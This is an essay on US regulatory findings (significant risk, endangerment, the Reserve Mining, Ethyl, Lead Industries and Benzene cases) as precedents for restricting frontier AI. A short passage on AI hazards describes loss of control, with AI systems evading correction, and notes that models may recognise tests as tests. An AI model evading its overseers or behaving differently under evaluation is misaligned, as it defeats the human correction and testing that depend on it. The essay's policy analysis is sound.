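# Significant-Risk and De Minimis Findings in US Regulatory Law as Precedents for Frontier AI

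## How US law decides when a hazard may be regulated

In the United States, an agency usually has to make a finding about a danger before it can restrict the activity that causes it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must find a significant risk before it limits workers' exposure to a chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must judge that a pollutant from cars may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public before it sets emission limits. Agencies, companies and judges have disagreed since the 1970s about how much danger is enough and how good the evidence has to be.

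Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, raises the same dispute over who must show what, and to what standard, before the government may restrict a developer. A restriction here means a legal duty that limits what the developer may build, use or release. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident is lighter, and a legislature can impose one without settling how dangerous the models are.

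There is no general American rule on the point. Each statute sets its own condition, and some set none.

### From statute to rule to court

A federal agency has only the power that Congress gives it. Congress lets agencies write detailed rules largely because they have technical staff who can fill in what a statute leaves open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Under the default procedure, set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule, names its legal authority, and lets anyone comment, typically for at least 30 days. It then reviews the comments, makes any changes it thinks are needed, and publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and answers to the comments. The final rule binds people and courts as a statute would. For larger rules, an executive order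 also requires the agency to give the White House budget office an analysis showing that the benefits justify the costs, in addition to whatever the statute requires.

The Act exempts some decisions from this procedure, including those involving military and foreign affairs functions and those where public comment would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. An administration that treats a powerful AI model as a national security matter may therefore be able to act without building any public record of the danger.

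As it develops a rule, the agency writes down its findings, which are formal conclusions of fact. When a statute makes a particular finding a condition of the agency's power, a rule issued without it is unlawful, however sensible the rule may be. The studies, testimony and comments behind the findings make up the record. The findings and the record must be adequate before anyone sues, because a court judges the agency on the reasons it gave at the time, and government lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

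The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains the two standards courts use to decide whether an agency has supported its decision well enough. Under the first, a court strikes down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to its expertise. Judges are not supposed to substitute their own preferences for the agency's, but they can still be exacting. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an EPA air pollution rule because EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one public comment.

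"Substantial evidence" means only as much evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The standard applies to formal, trial-like proceedings, and Congress also wrote it into the workplace safety statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the difference between this standard and the arbitrary-or-capricious standard appears to be nominal, and neither requires scientific certainty.

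Judges give agencies much less room on what the statute means. Until 2024, they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under the doctrine named for the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what the words mean, though they may still find an agency's experience persuasive. The effect on results is unclear. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, whose count the Congressional Research Service cites, found that agencies won 77.4% of the time when appeals courts applied the old doctrine and 53.6% when they did not. Richard Pierce reviewed several such studies and thought the choice of doctrine made a barely detectable difference. Bolinder (2026), a law professor, argues that courts should sharply separate two kinds of review, being strict about whether an agency acts lawfully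 and more lenient about its discretionary choices.

If Congress let an agency restrict AI models that pose a "significant risk", a court would first decide for itself what those words require, and then review the agency's evidence with some deference. If the agency lost on the evidence, it could gather more and try again, but more data would not overcome a ruling that it had misread the statute.

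The side that wants a rule ordinarily has to prove the case for it. Justice John Paul Stevens described this as the normal position in the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene ruling, which required OSHA to find a significant risk. He added that Congress had sometimes shifted the burden for toxic substances, so that whoever opposed the rule had to prove the substance safe (text on FindLaw). Who bears the burden may matter more for AI than it did for chemicals. University scientists can study benzene without an oil company's permission, but developers run most of the tests on an unreleased model and hold the results. An agency with the ordinary burden would therefore have to prove that a model is dangerous when it may not be able to examine it. Reporting duties, though light, could supply the evidence an agency would later need to justify a restriction.

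### Trigger and stringency

A town's bylaws might let the roads department lower the speed limit on a street only after it finds the street dangerous for pedestrians. That finding is the trigger, the condition that must be met before officials may use a legal power to restrict. Stringency is how strict the rule is once the trigger is met, such as whether the new limit is 25 miles an hour or 15. A driver may argue that 15 is absurdly low, but that argument is about stringency and doesn't show that the street is safe.

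The difference between whether an agency may regulate a hazard and how strictly it may do so can decide a lawsuit. When OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, the resulting case raised the question of whether the agency had to weigh the cost of the lower limit against its benefits. The Supreme Court did not decide that question, because OSHA had not made the finding it needed before it could set any new limit.

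*EPA Memorandum from Henry Habicht*, a 1992 instruction to the agency's staff, explains that environmental laws bring in costs, technical feasibility and politics at various stages, both in deciding whether to regulate and in deciding how strictly. Its example is a pesticide that poses a moderate risk to some people but is important to the nation's food supply. EPA might leave it on the market with limits on its use. A pure test of danger would not allow the agency to weigh that benefit. The complaint that a licensing scheme for AI would be ruinously expensive is usually an argument about how strict the rule should be, but under a statute that makes cost part of the decision whether to regulate, it could defeat the rule at the outset.

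Four triggers recur in US law.

| Trigger | What must hold before the power exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk | The agency finds that existing conditions pose a significant risk of material harm, and that a rule can reduce it | Occupational Safety and Health Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 1980 |
| Reasonably anticipated endangerment | The agency judges that pollution may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare | Clean Air Act, on emissions from new cars |
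| Unreasonable risk | The agency finds a risk that is unreasonable, which usually (not always) means weighing the harm against the cost of preventing it | Toxic Substances Control Act |
| Legislative listing | No agency finding; the legislature names the substance, product or class itself | Clean Air Act, on hazardous air pollutants |

The Clean Air Act appears twice because each trigger belongs to a particular provision, and a single statute can contain several triggers. The rows are not ordered by difficulty. An unreasonable-risk test can be harder to meet than a significant-risk test, since the agency may have to prove the danger and also defend its cost calculations. Listing requires the least from the agency because the legislature has already assessed the hazard or has chosen to skip that step. State laws on frontier AI use a form of listing when they define the models they cover by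 a training threshold of 10^26 operations, since no official has to find that a particular model above the threshold is dangerous.

### Individual risk and population risk

Individual risk and population risk both measure the size of a risk, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person is harmed over a stated period, such as a 45-year working life. Population risk is the total number of people the hazard is expected to harm.

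If 1,000 workers each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of fatal cancer from their job, the expected toll is one death. If 10 million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of fatal cancer from something in their water, the expected toll is ten deaths, even though each person's risk is a thousand times smaller. An agency concerned with fairness to the most exposed person would act on the workplace hazard, while one concerned with total deaths would act on the water.

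Habicht wanted EPA's staff to report both figures, along with any especially exposed or susceptible groups. He also warned against treating a one-in-a-million risk for the average person as equal to a one-in-a-million risk for the most exposed person. EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* still begins the planning stage with the question of who is at risk, whether an individual, the general population, or a group such as children.

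The distinction between individual risk and expected deaths matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people somewhere in a country of 340 million. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, but the risk to any one resident is about 1 in 34 million a year, which looks trivial compared with the risks in the workplace example. A legal test based only on individual risk would probably allow the model, while one based on expected deaths might not. Even the ten deaths are only an average, since nobody would die in 999 years out of 1,000 and 10,000 people would die in the other. Habicht thought multiplying average risk by the number of people exposed was sometimes appropriate for cancer-causing substances whose risk rises linearly with exposure, but inappropriate for most other harms.

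### The AI hazards at issue

The debate over binding rules for frontier models centers on three hazards. The first is weapons assistance, in which a model helps a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon. The second is autonomous cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems with little human direction. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the command of the people responsible for it and evades their attempts to correct it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists all three. It argues that rules should cover models that could have such capabilities as well as models shown to have them, because developers cannot reliably predict which models will have them and many precautions must be taken before anyone knows.

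AI systems have become much more capable since then. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries, estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer systems far exceed that figure. By November, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) described models that match or exceed human baselines on some types of task and increasingly work as agents, planning and carrying out long jobs with tools.

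The evidence of danger is strongest for cyberattacks, where Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in real operations. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). It is still unclear how much any of this raises the chance of an attack, since making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights this uncertainty from the February survey. Even so,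 *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terror attack as a credible concern, and it offers nine falsifiable predictions about how the first might happen.

Loss of control is the hardest of the three to document. The World Internet Conference lists it among risks whose triggering conditions nobody yet understands well. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (goals at odds with what their developers intend), but concedes that the models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes. If they do, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it appears. In November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that AI companies were already facing lawsuits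 over loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Each trigger in the table reflects a choice about which mistake is more acceptable. The choice matters for the biological tests, where a result of "We could not rule it out" gives a careful company reason to add safeguards. That result would not be enough for an agency that must prove a danger more likely than not, as the benzene ruling required of OSHA.

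### What "precedent" means here

Writers on AI policy often use "precedent" loosely, for any older regime that might teach something. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched the federal government for such cases and scored agencies on five measures, including how many restrictions they impose, how often they fine large companies, and how much their rules deal with risk and uncertainty. EPA ranked first, with about twice the score of the second-place Federal Reserve. They offer the ranking as a list of candidates for study and warn against taking it as an endorsement. They dropped a sixth measure, attention to improbable disasters, because they could not get valid results for it, though that is where AI most needs a comparison. EPA's top-scoring regulation, on hazardous air pollutants, rests largely on a list that Congress wrote, and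 regulating a listed pollutant requires no finding of risk.

In the narrower legal sense, a precedent is a decision that later courts must follow, and the benzene ruling is a precedent about one statute. Stevens was interpreting two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, one that defines a workplace standard as "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment and one that governs toxic materials. The ruling does not control how courts read an AI statute with different wording, and it does not bind legislatures. Within constitutional limits, Congress could give an AI regulator a lower threshold than significant risk, make developers prove their models safe, or write the restrictions into the statute itself. State legislatures have similar choices for their own laws, unless federal law displaces those laws.

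The Benzene decision would influence AI law by analogy, most plausibly where Congress had been vague. Stevens thought it unreasonable to assume, without a clear mandate, that Congress meant to let OSHA regulate industry over any risk, however small. A judge could reason the same way about a loosely worded AI statute. Stevens also suggested (opinion text at FindLaw) that a statute requiring no showing of significance might be unconstitutional because it would give an agency too much legislative power. The Court did not decide that point, and the concern applies to power Congress delegates to an agency, not to restrictions a legislature writes itself.

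## 1975 to 1977: acting on danger before harm is proved

In 1975 and 1976, a few years before the benzene ruling, two federal appeals courts upheld restrictions on pollution that nobody had proved harmful at the levels in question. The cases concerned mine waste in Lake Superior and lead in gasoline. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act in line with the gasoline decision.

### Fibers in Lake Superior

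The Reserve Mining Company, owned by the steelmakers Armco and Republic, processed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota. It dumped 67,000 tons of leftover rock a day into Lake Superior, according to a digest in the Environmental Law Reporter (1974). In *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1974), the trial court found that currents carried tiny mineral fibers from the waste toward Duluth, where substantial quantities ended up in the drinking water. Many of the fibers matched a type of asbestos in shape and chemistry. The court ordered the company to stop its discharges at once, but the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, suspended the order while it considered the case.

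Doctors knew that breathing asbestos causes cancer, but they had little evidence about drinking it, as the people of Duluth were doing. Judge J. Skelly Wright reviewed that evidence a year later in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline. A court-commissioned study had found no fibers in the bodies of long-time residents. Animal experiments were ambiguous on whether swallowed fibers could pass out of the gut. Asbestos workers had more gastrointestinal cancer than other people, and some researchers thought the workers had swallowed some of the dust they breathed in, but nobody had confirmed this.

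The Eighth Circuit (1975) nevertheless ruled that the discharges posed a potential threat serious enough for the law to address. The federal water pollution statute covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the judges read "endangering" to include potential harm. A reasonable medical concern based on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" was enough.

The doubtful evidence was enough to satisfy the trigger, but it reduced the stringency of the remedy. The court told Reserve to act promptly on its air emissions, because breathing the fibers was the better-documented danger. For the water, it gave the company a reasonable time to move its dumping onto land. The plant produced 12 percent of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, and the judges thought a danger that was neither "imminent" nor "certain" did not justify the economic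 damage of an immediate shutdown.

The dumping had to end by April 15, 1980, and by then the fear had largely passed. Studies of Duluth's population failed to confirm that the water posed any serious threat, according to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry. This is consistent with the court's ruling, which had described the probability of harm as low, but it shows that a rule of this kind will sometimes make companies pay to remove a danger that may never have existed.

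### Lead in gasoline

Refiners had added lead compounds to gasoline since 1923 to stop engines knocking. In November 1973 EPA ordered them to cut the average lead content in steps, from 1.7 grams a gallon at the start of 1975 to 0.5 grams in 1979. Section 211 of the Clean Air Act allowed EPA to control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA said lead from car exhausts met this test because it presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, particularly children.

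Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts. The effect of lead from cars was hard to isolate because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, and it all mixed in the blood. Lead was in the air everywhere, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Air concentrations had been at their then-current level for only 15 to 20 years, too short a time to reveal the effects of lifetime exposure, and scientists could not ethically expose people to harmful doses as an experiment.

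EPA relied instead on many incomplete studies. It treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, though clear symptoms usually appeared only at 80 or more. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners breathed air with about twice the lead found in the most polluted cities, and their blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 micrograms in 18 weeks. A survey of seven cities found no relationship between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood, but it also found that within each metropolitan area, people in the city had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. EPA gave more weight to the second result, reasoning that diets differ less within one area than between distant cities.

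Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers and refiners sued. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down by two votes to one, but all nine judges reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four in March 1976.

### Danger as probability and severity

Wright, writing for the majority, thought the companies misread an ordinary word when they argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, he reasoned, so a law against danger has to let the government act before the damage happens.

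Ethyl's fallback argument was that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected that too. He wrote that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, so a small chance of a grave harm can endanger the public, as can a large chance of a milder one. His example was *Reserve Mining*, where the chance of cancer was slight but cancer was bad enough to justify action.

Suppose one pollutant has an 80% chance of making 10,000 people ill for a day each. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 10,000, or 8,000 days of healthy life. A second pollutant has only a 1% chance of doing any harm, but if it does, it will kill 100 people who would each have lived another 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 100 × 10,000, or 10,000 days. Ethyl's test would let EPA regulate the first pollutant but not the second, although the second is worse on average.

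If an agency acted whenever the expected harm reached 5,000 days, the probability it needed would be 5,000 divided by the severity of the harm in days. That comes to 50% for the mild illness and 0.5% for the deaths. Wright described this relationship when he called the risk needed to justify regulation "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided", but he did not set a threshold or require EPA to do any arithmetic.

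Without limits, the formula would justify almost any regulation. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people would have an expected loss of 80,000 days, far above the threshold. Wright wrote in a footnote that the rule "must be confined to reasonable limits". He cited an earlier case in which his court had let the Atomic Energy Commission give only minimal consideration to the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so improbable. He added that even a certain harm might be too trivial to justify regulation. The footnote gives no figures for either limit, so the rule is least clear for improbable catastrophes, including those that people fear from AI.

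Wright also separated legal proof from scientific proof. Scientists typically want to be 95% sure before they call something a fact, whereas an ordinary civil jury needs to be only 51% sure. He thought agencies had at least as much freedom as juries. These percentages measure confidence in a finding, which may itself be that a risk exists. An agency can be fairly sure of a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, and act on it, without believing that the disaster is likely.

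### What EPA still had to do

The majority did not let EPA act on "hunches or wild guesses". EPA had to consider all the relevant medical and scientific evidence, explain its reasoning, and consider whether emission limits on new cars would be a better answer. It could count lead from gasoline together with lead from food and paint, but gasoline had to add a significant amount to the total. Before banning an additive, it had to find that the likely replacement would be less dangerous.

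The judges themselves read a record of more than 10,000 pages, but only to decide whether EPA had a rational basis for its conclusion. Wright remarked that the court might equally have upheld a decision not to regulate lead. *Ethyl* therefore allowed EPA to act on uncertain evidence but did not require it to.

Two members of the majority disagreed about how closely judges should review the science. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that "technically illiterate judges" were unreliable reviewers of it and should concentrate on whether the agency had followed a good procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress delegated broad powers to agencies on the understanding that courts would check the substance of their decisions, so judges had to learn enough to check it.

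### The dissent

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, joined by two colleagues, rejected Wright's distinction between assessing risks and finding facts. He wrote that every real risk assessment rests on facts. He argued that because Americans had been burning leaded gasoline for 50 years, the best evidence that it would hurt people in future would be evidence that it had already hurt them. He accepted that EPA could take other sources of lead into account, but thought it had to show that cars added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard.

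His argument from past experience is strong for a hazard that has existed unchanged for decades but weaker for a new or growing one. Wright answered that lead had been in the air at its 1970s concentrations for only part of that time.

Wilkey's attack on the evidence was harder to answer. The seven-city survey had found at most three people out of 1,935 with blood lead at EPA's warning level, yet EPA concluded, largely from studies of people such as garage workers and traffic police, that a significant portion of urban adults were overexposed. Wright defended these studies as an early warning for everyone else. Wilkey pointed out that EPA had never given that explanation, and a court is supposed to judge an agency by the reasons the agency gave. EPA had dismissed comparisons between New York and Philadelphia because diets might differ, but it accepted comparisons between rich suburbs and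 poor city neighborhoods, where diets surely differed.

He also objected that other federal departments had criticized EPA's first two health reports, and that EPA published the third on the same day as the final rule. Some of the studies in that third report had reached EPA only weeks before, so outsiders had little chance to challenge them.

Judge George MacKinnon dissented separately. He agreed that the statute gave EPA strong precautionary powers, but he would have required EPA to show a present or future danger with a demonstrable basis in fact. He would have sent the rule back for another round of comment. EPA might have won later with a better record under either his view or Wilkey's.

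### Congress changes the words

*Ethyl* had interpreted one section of the Clean Air Act, whose other sections used different language. In August 1977 Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which replaced the varied wording with a single phrase.

| Section of the Clean Air Act | What it covers | Condition for acting before 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | Pollutants that need national air quality standards | The pollutant "has an adverse effect on public health or welfare" |
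| 202 | Emissions from new motor vehicles | The emission causes or contributes to, or is likely to cause or contribute to, air pollution that "endangers the public health or welfare" |
| 211 | Fuels and fuel additives | The emission products "will endanger the public health or welfare" |

Since 1977 the test in all three sections has been whether, in the judgment of EPA's Administrator, the pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The same phrase appears in section 111, which covers new factories and power plants, and section 231, which covers aircraft. EPA relied on section 202 for its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases, which it has since repealed.

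The 1977 change went further than *Ethyl*. Wright had read section 108 as requiring actual harm, and had used that contrast to argue that section 211 did not. After 1977, both sections were precautionary. Congress also added an explicit reference to the Administrator's judgment to section 211, which the companies had emphasized was missing.

In its report explaining the bill, the House committee endorsed the *Ethyl* majority's approach and wanted it to apply throughout the Act's health provisions. EPA was to weigh risks and project future trends instead of waiting for proof of actual harm. It was to consider the combined effect of all sources of a pollutant and protect susceptible people as well as healthy adults. An article in the Environmental Law Reporter (1991) also notes that the legislative history emphasizes the role of judgment.

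The committee described its position as a middle road between holding EPA to a nearly impossible standard of proof and making polluters prove their emissions safe before they could operate. The burden of proof stayed with EPA, which now had to establish a reasonable expectation of danger.

### Lead Industries v. EPA

The first large test of this approach again involved lead. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA in 1975 to make it set a national air quality standard for lead, and won. Such a standard reaches much further than a rule about gasoline because every state must produce a plan to meet it. In 1978 EPA set the limit at 1.5 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air.

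EPA based its limit for lead in air on the blood lead levels of young children, the group it considered most sensitive. It wanted 99.5% of them to stay below 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, and calculated that the average would have to be 15. It attributed 12 of those 15 to food, paint and other sources that an air standard could not control, which left 3 for air. Each microgram of lead per cubic meter of air added about 2 micrograms per deciliter to a child's blood, so EPA divided 3 by 2 and set the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter.

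The lead industry objected that EPA was guarding against blood changes that made nobody visibly ill. Chief Judge Wright, again writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the standard in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (June 1980). He described findings that lead began to interfere with the body's production of heme, which carries oxygen in the blood, at 15 to 20 micrograms in children, less than half the warning level EPA had used in 1973. The evidence on lead had grown stronger since *Ethyl*, unlike the evidence on Duluth's water.

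By then the dispute was mainly over how strict the standard should be, because EPA had already conceded in the earlier lawsuit that lead was harmful. The Act required EPA to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety", and the court left the size of that margin to the Administrator. It also held, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1980), that EPA did not have to consider whether the standard was affordable or technically feasible. No one on the panel dissented, including MacKinnon, who had dissented in *Ethyl*. The court issued its decision on June 27, five days before the Supreme Court ruled on benzene.

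## 1980: the Benzene decision and the significant-risk finding

On July 2, 1980, the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down OSHA's limit of 1 part per million (ppm) for benzene in workplace air. The case, *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, is usually known as the Benzene case. The D.C. Circuit had just let EPA set its lead standard without regard to cost, and OSHA believed that its own statute gave it similar freedom over chemicals that cause cancer. The five justices who voted against the limit wrote four opinions, and no more than four of them agreed on any one reason. The significant-risk requirement is the reason that lasted.

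### OSHA's policy on carcinogens

Benzene is an ingredient of motor fuel and a raw material for solvents, detergents and pesticides. Breathing air with 20,000 ppm of benzene for a few minutes can kill, and persistent exposure above about 25 to 40 ppm can lead to fatal blood disease. In 1971 OSHA adopted a limit of 10 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day, from a 1969 national consensus standard.

Researchers then linked benzene to leukemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, in people who had breathed far more than 10 ppm. Turkish shoemakers, for example, had worked in 150 to 650 ppm. In 1976 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA's research arm, called the link conclusive, although it still lacked data on the dose-response relationship, or how the chance of leukemia changes with exposure. It recommended a limit of 1 ppm. NIOSH's witnesses later explained that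 they had first chosen this number for another chemical, vinyl chloride, because that was about the lowest level simple instruments could detect. They also worried that a lower benzene limit might require employers to remove the small amounts normally present in the atmosphere.

OSHA treated all carcinogens the same way. Once it had shown that a substance causes cancer at some dose, it presumed that no dose was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set the limit at the lowest feasible level. A level was feasible if employers had the technology to reach it and could pay for it without ruining their industry. Evidence about leukemia at 10 ppm therefore made no difference. When OSHA proposed the new benzene limit in 1977, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

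The presumption had some scientific support in the "one-hit" theory, which holds that a single molecule of a carcinogen can damage a cell's DNA and eventually produce a tumor. Industry witnesses replied that the body can neutralize the molecule, repair the damage or destroy the mutated cell. Some scientists on each side thought that each person probably has an exposure threshold below which they will not get cancer, but that these thresholds vary greatly and nobody can calculate them. Even the industry's witnesses conceded that only a limit of zero would protect every worker with certainty.

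### The evidence at 10 ppm and the cost of the rule

OSHA's first evidence that benzene was dangerous near 10 ppm came from a NIOSH study of 748 workers at two Ohio plants, which found seven leukemia deaths where 1.4 were expected. NIOSH's interim report put the workers' exposure at between zero and 15 ppm, partly because a 1946 state report had described the air at one plant as within "safe" limits. But in 1946 "safe" meant up to 100 ppm, and a 1948 survey of the other plant had found levels well over 100 ppm, with peaks of 1,000. OSHA conceded that it could not tie the deaths to any particular exposure level.

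The remaining study, by Dow Chemical, found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 were expected. The three workers appeared never to have been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof that low exposure causes leukemia, because the three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens and because no one in a more heavily exposed group had died of leukemia. OSHA said only that the study was consistent with a risk.

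OSHA estimated that the rule would require $266 million for equipment, $187 million to $205 million in first-year operating costs, and about $34 million a year after that. Justice John Paul Stevens calculated from OSHA's figures that only 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. Over two-thirds of them worked in rubber manufacturing, where OSHA assumed that employers could switch to other solvents and the initial cost was $1,390 per worker. In the refineries that produce benzene, the initial cost was $82,000 per worker for 300 workers. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, called these averages highly misleading because employers would pay most of the cost only once and the equipment would also protect workers hired later.

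Oil companies and other producers and users of benzene sued before the limit took effect. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in 1978, holding that OSHA had to estimate a standard's benefits and show that they bore a reasonable relationship to its costs. Three other appeals courts had upheld OSHA limits on asbestos, vinyl chloride and coke-oven fumes in broadly similar disputes, according to a 1981 comment in the Ohio State Law Journal, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*. The Supreme Court took the case while the appeals courts were divided.

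### "Safe" and "risk-free"

The parties disagreed about how to read two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Section 3(8) defines a standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe or healthful employment. Section 6(b)(5), which covers toxic materials, requires the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA, to choose the standard that best assures "to the extent feasible" that no employee will suffer material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. The government argued that section 6(b)(5) controlled and that section 3(8) added almost nothing. The industry argued that the two sections together required a standard's costs to be roughly in proportion to its benefits.

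Stevens accepted neither reading. Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart joined his opinion, and Justice Lewis Powell joined most of it. Lawyers call this a plurality opinion because it announces the result without a majority behind all its reasoning.

Stevens started from the word "safe". People drive cars and breathe city air, and both carry some risk, but few would call either unsafe. He reasoned that a workplace is likewise unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. Since section 3(8) allows only standards that help make workplaces safe, OSHA must first find that the workplaces in question are unsafe, meaning that a significant risk exists under current conditions and that a change in practices can eliminate or lessen it. For benzene, current conditions meant the 10 ppm limit already in force.

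OSHA must find a significant risk before it can issue a rule, and section 6(b)(5) then governs how strict the rule must be. Marshall complained that Stevens had made the strict language of section 6(b)(5) superfluous. Stevens replied that the language would still direct OSHA to choose a highly protective limit once the agency had shown that it needed one.

The rest of the Act gave him some support. OSHA must find a "grave danger" before it can issue an emergency standard, which skips the usual procedure. Stevens thought it would be odd for Congress to require that finding for temporary rules and none for permanent ones. He also relied on a Senate debate in which Peter Dominick of Colorado attacked an early draft that promised workers protection from "any" impairment of health. Dominick asked how an employer could guarantee that protection to workers exposed to Florida's mosquitoes. The Senate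 changed "any" to "material", and Stevens inferred that Congress did not expect workplaces without risk. Marshall answered this argument well by pointing out that the draft Dominick attacked already contained the words "reasonably necessary or appropriate", and nobody in the debate suggested that they solved his problem.

### The fear of unlimited power

Stevens was more worried about the consequences of OSHA's policy. NIOSH had published a list of 2,415 potential occupational carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively classified 269 of them as proven carcinogens. On OSHA's reading of the Act, evidence that a substance caused cancer at very high doses would justify the lowest feasible limit everywhere, however small the actual exposure and however many experts thought the risk trivial. Stevens would not read the Act that way without a clear mandate from Congress.

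Stevens also had a constitutional reason for requiring a significant-risk finding. He wrote that the Act might delegate too much power to OSHA if it did not require the agency to quantify a risk well enough to call it significant "in an understandable way". The Court had last struck down an act of Congress on that ground in 1935, and Stevens preferred a reading that avoided the problem.

OSHA's own conduct also weakened its case. It had set an "action level" of 0.5 ppm, below which employers did not have to monitor the air or provide medical examinations. By its own theory, some workers below that level were at risk, and its consultant had told it that examining them was feasible, but OSHA decided that the small benefits did not justify the cost. Stevens concluded that OSHA was already ignoring insignificant risks, despite its reading of the statute.

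### Who had to prove what

OSHA argued that because no one had found a safe level of benzene, the industry should have to prove that one existed. Otherwise, the agency said, it would have to wait for workers to die. Stevens instead required OSHA to show by substantial evidence that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not presented a significant risk of material harm to health.

Stevens cited the federal pesticide statute as an example of a law that reversed the burden of proof, because it required manufacturers to show that their products were still safe. The workplace statute had no such provision, so he applied the ordinary rule, which put the burden on OSHA. OSHA had come closest to meeting that burden when it said that the benefits of the new limit were "likely" to be "appreciable". The Fifth Circuit had found no adequate evidence for that statement, and Stevens thought it would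 have been insufficient even with the evidence.

The phrase "more likely than not" applies to the existence of a significant risk. OSHA could meet the test by showing a 51% likelihood that lifetime exposure to 10 ppm of benzene gives each worker a small but significant chance of fatal cancer, without showing that any particular worker would probably die.

The test is still more demanding than the D.C. Circuit's approach in *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case, which let a small chance of a grave harm count as a danger. Suppose scientists think there is a 30% chance that a chemical kills 1 worker in 100 over a career and a 70% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is 0.3 × 0.01, or 3 in 1,000, which is high by most standards, but the chemical is more likely than not harmless. An agency could probably act under *Ethyl*, but under the Benzene test it would have to persuade a court either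 to treat the average as the risk or to accept a cautious assumption about which theory is true.

### Room for judgment

Stevens denied that his opinion left OSHA powerless against carcinogens. He wrote that the requirement to find a significant risk was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm. OSHA was responsible for deciding, at least initially, which risks were significant.

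Stevens gave two examples. If the odds were one in a billion that a person would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapors containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. OSHA later relied heavily on the one-in-a-thousand figure when it began to quantify risk in its standards.

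Justice Stevens distinguished the size of a risk from its significance. OSHA needed substantial evidence that a risk of a certain size existed, but whether a risk of that size was significant would be largely a policy judgment. He left open how closely courts should review that judgment.

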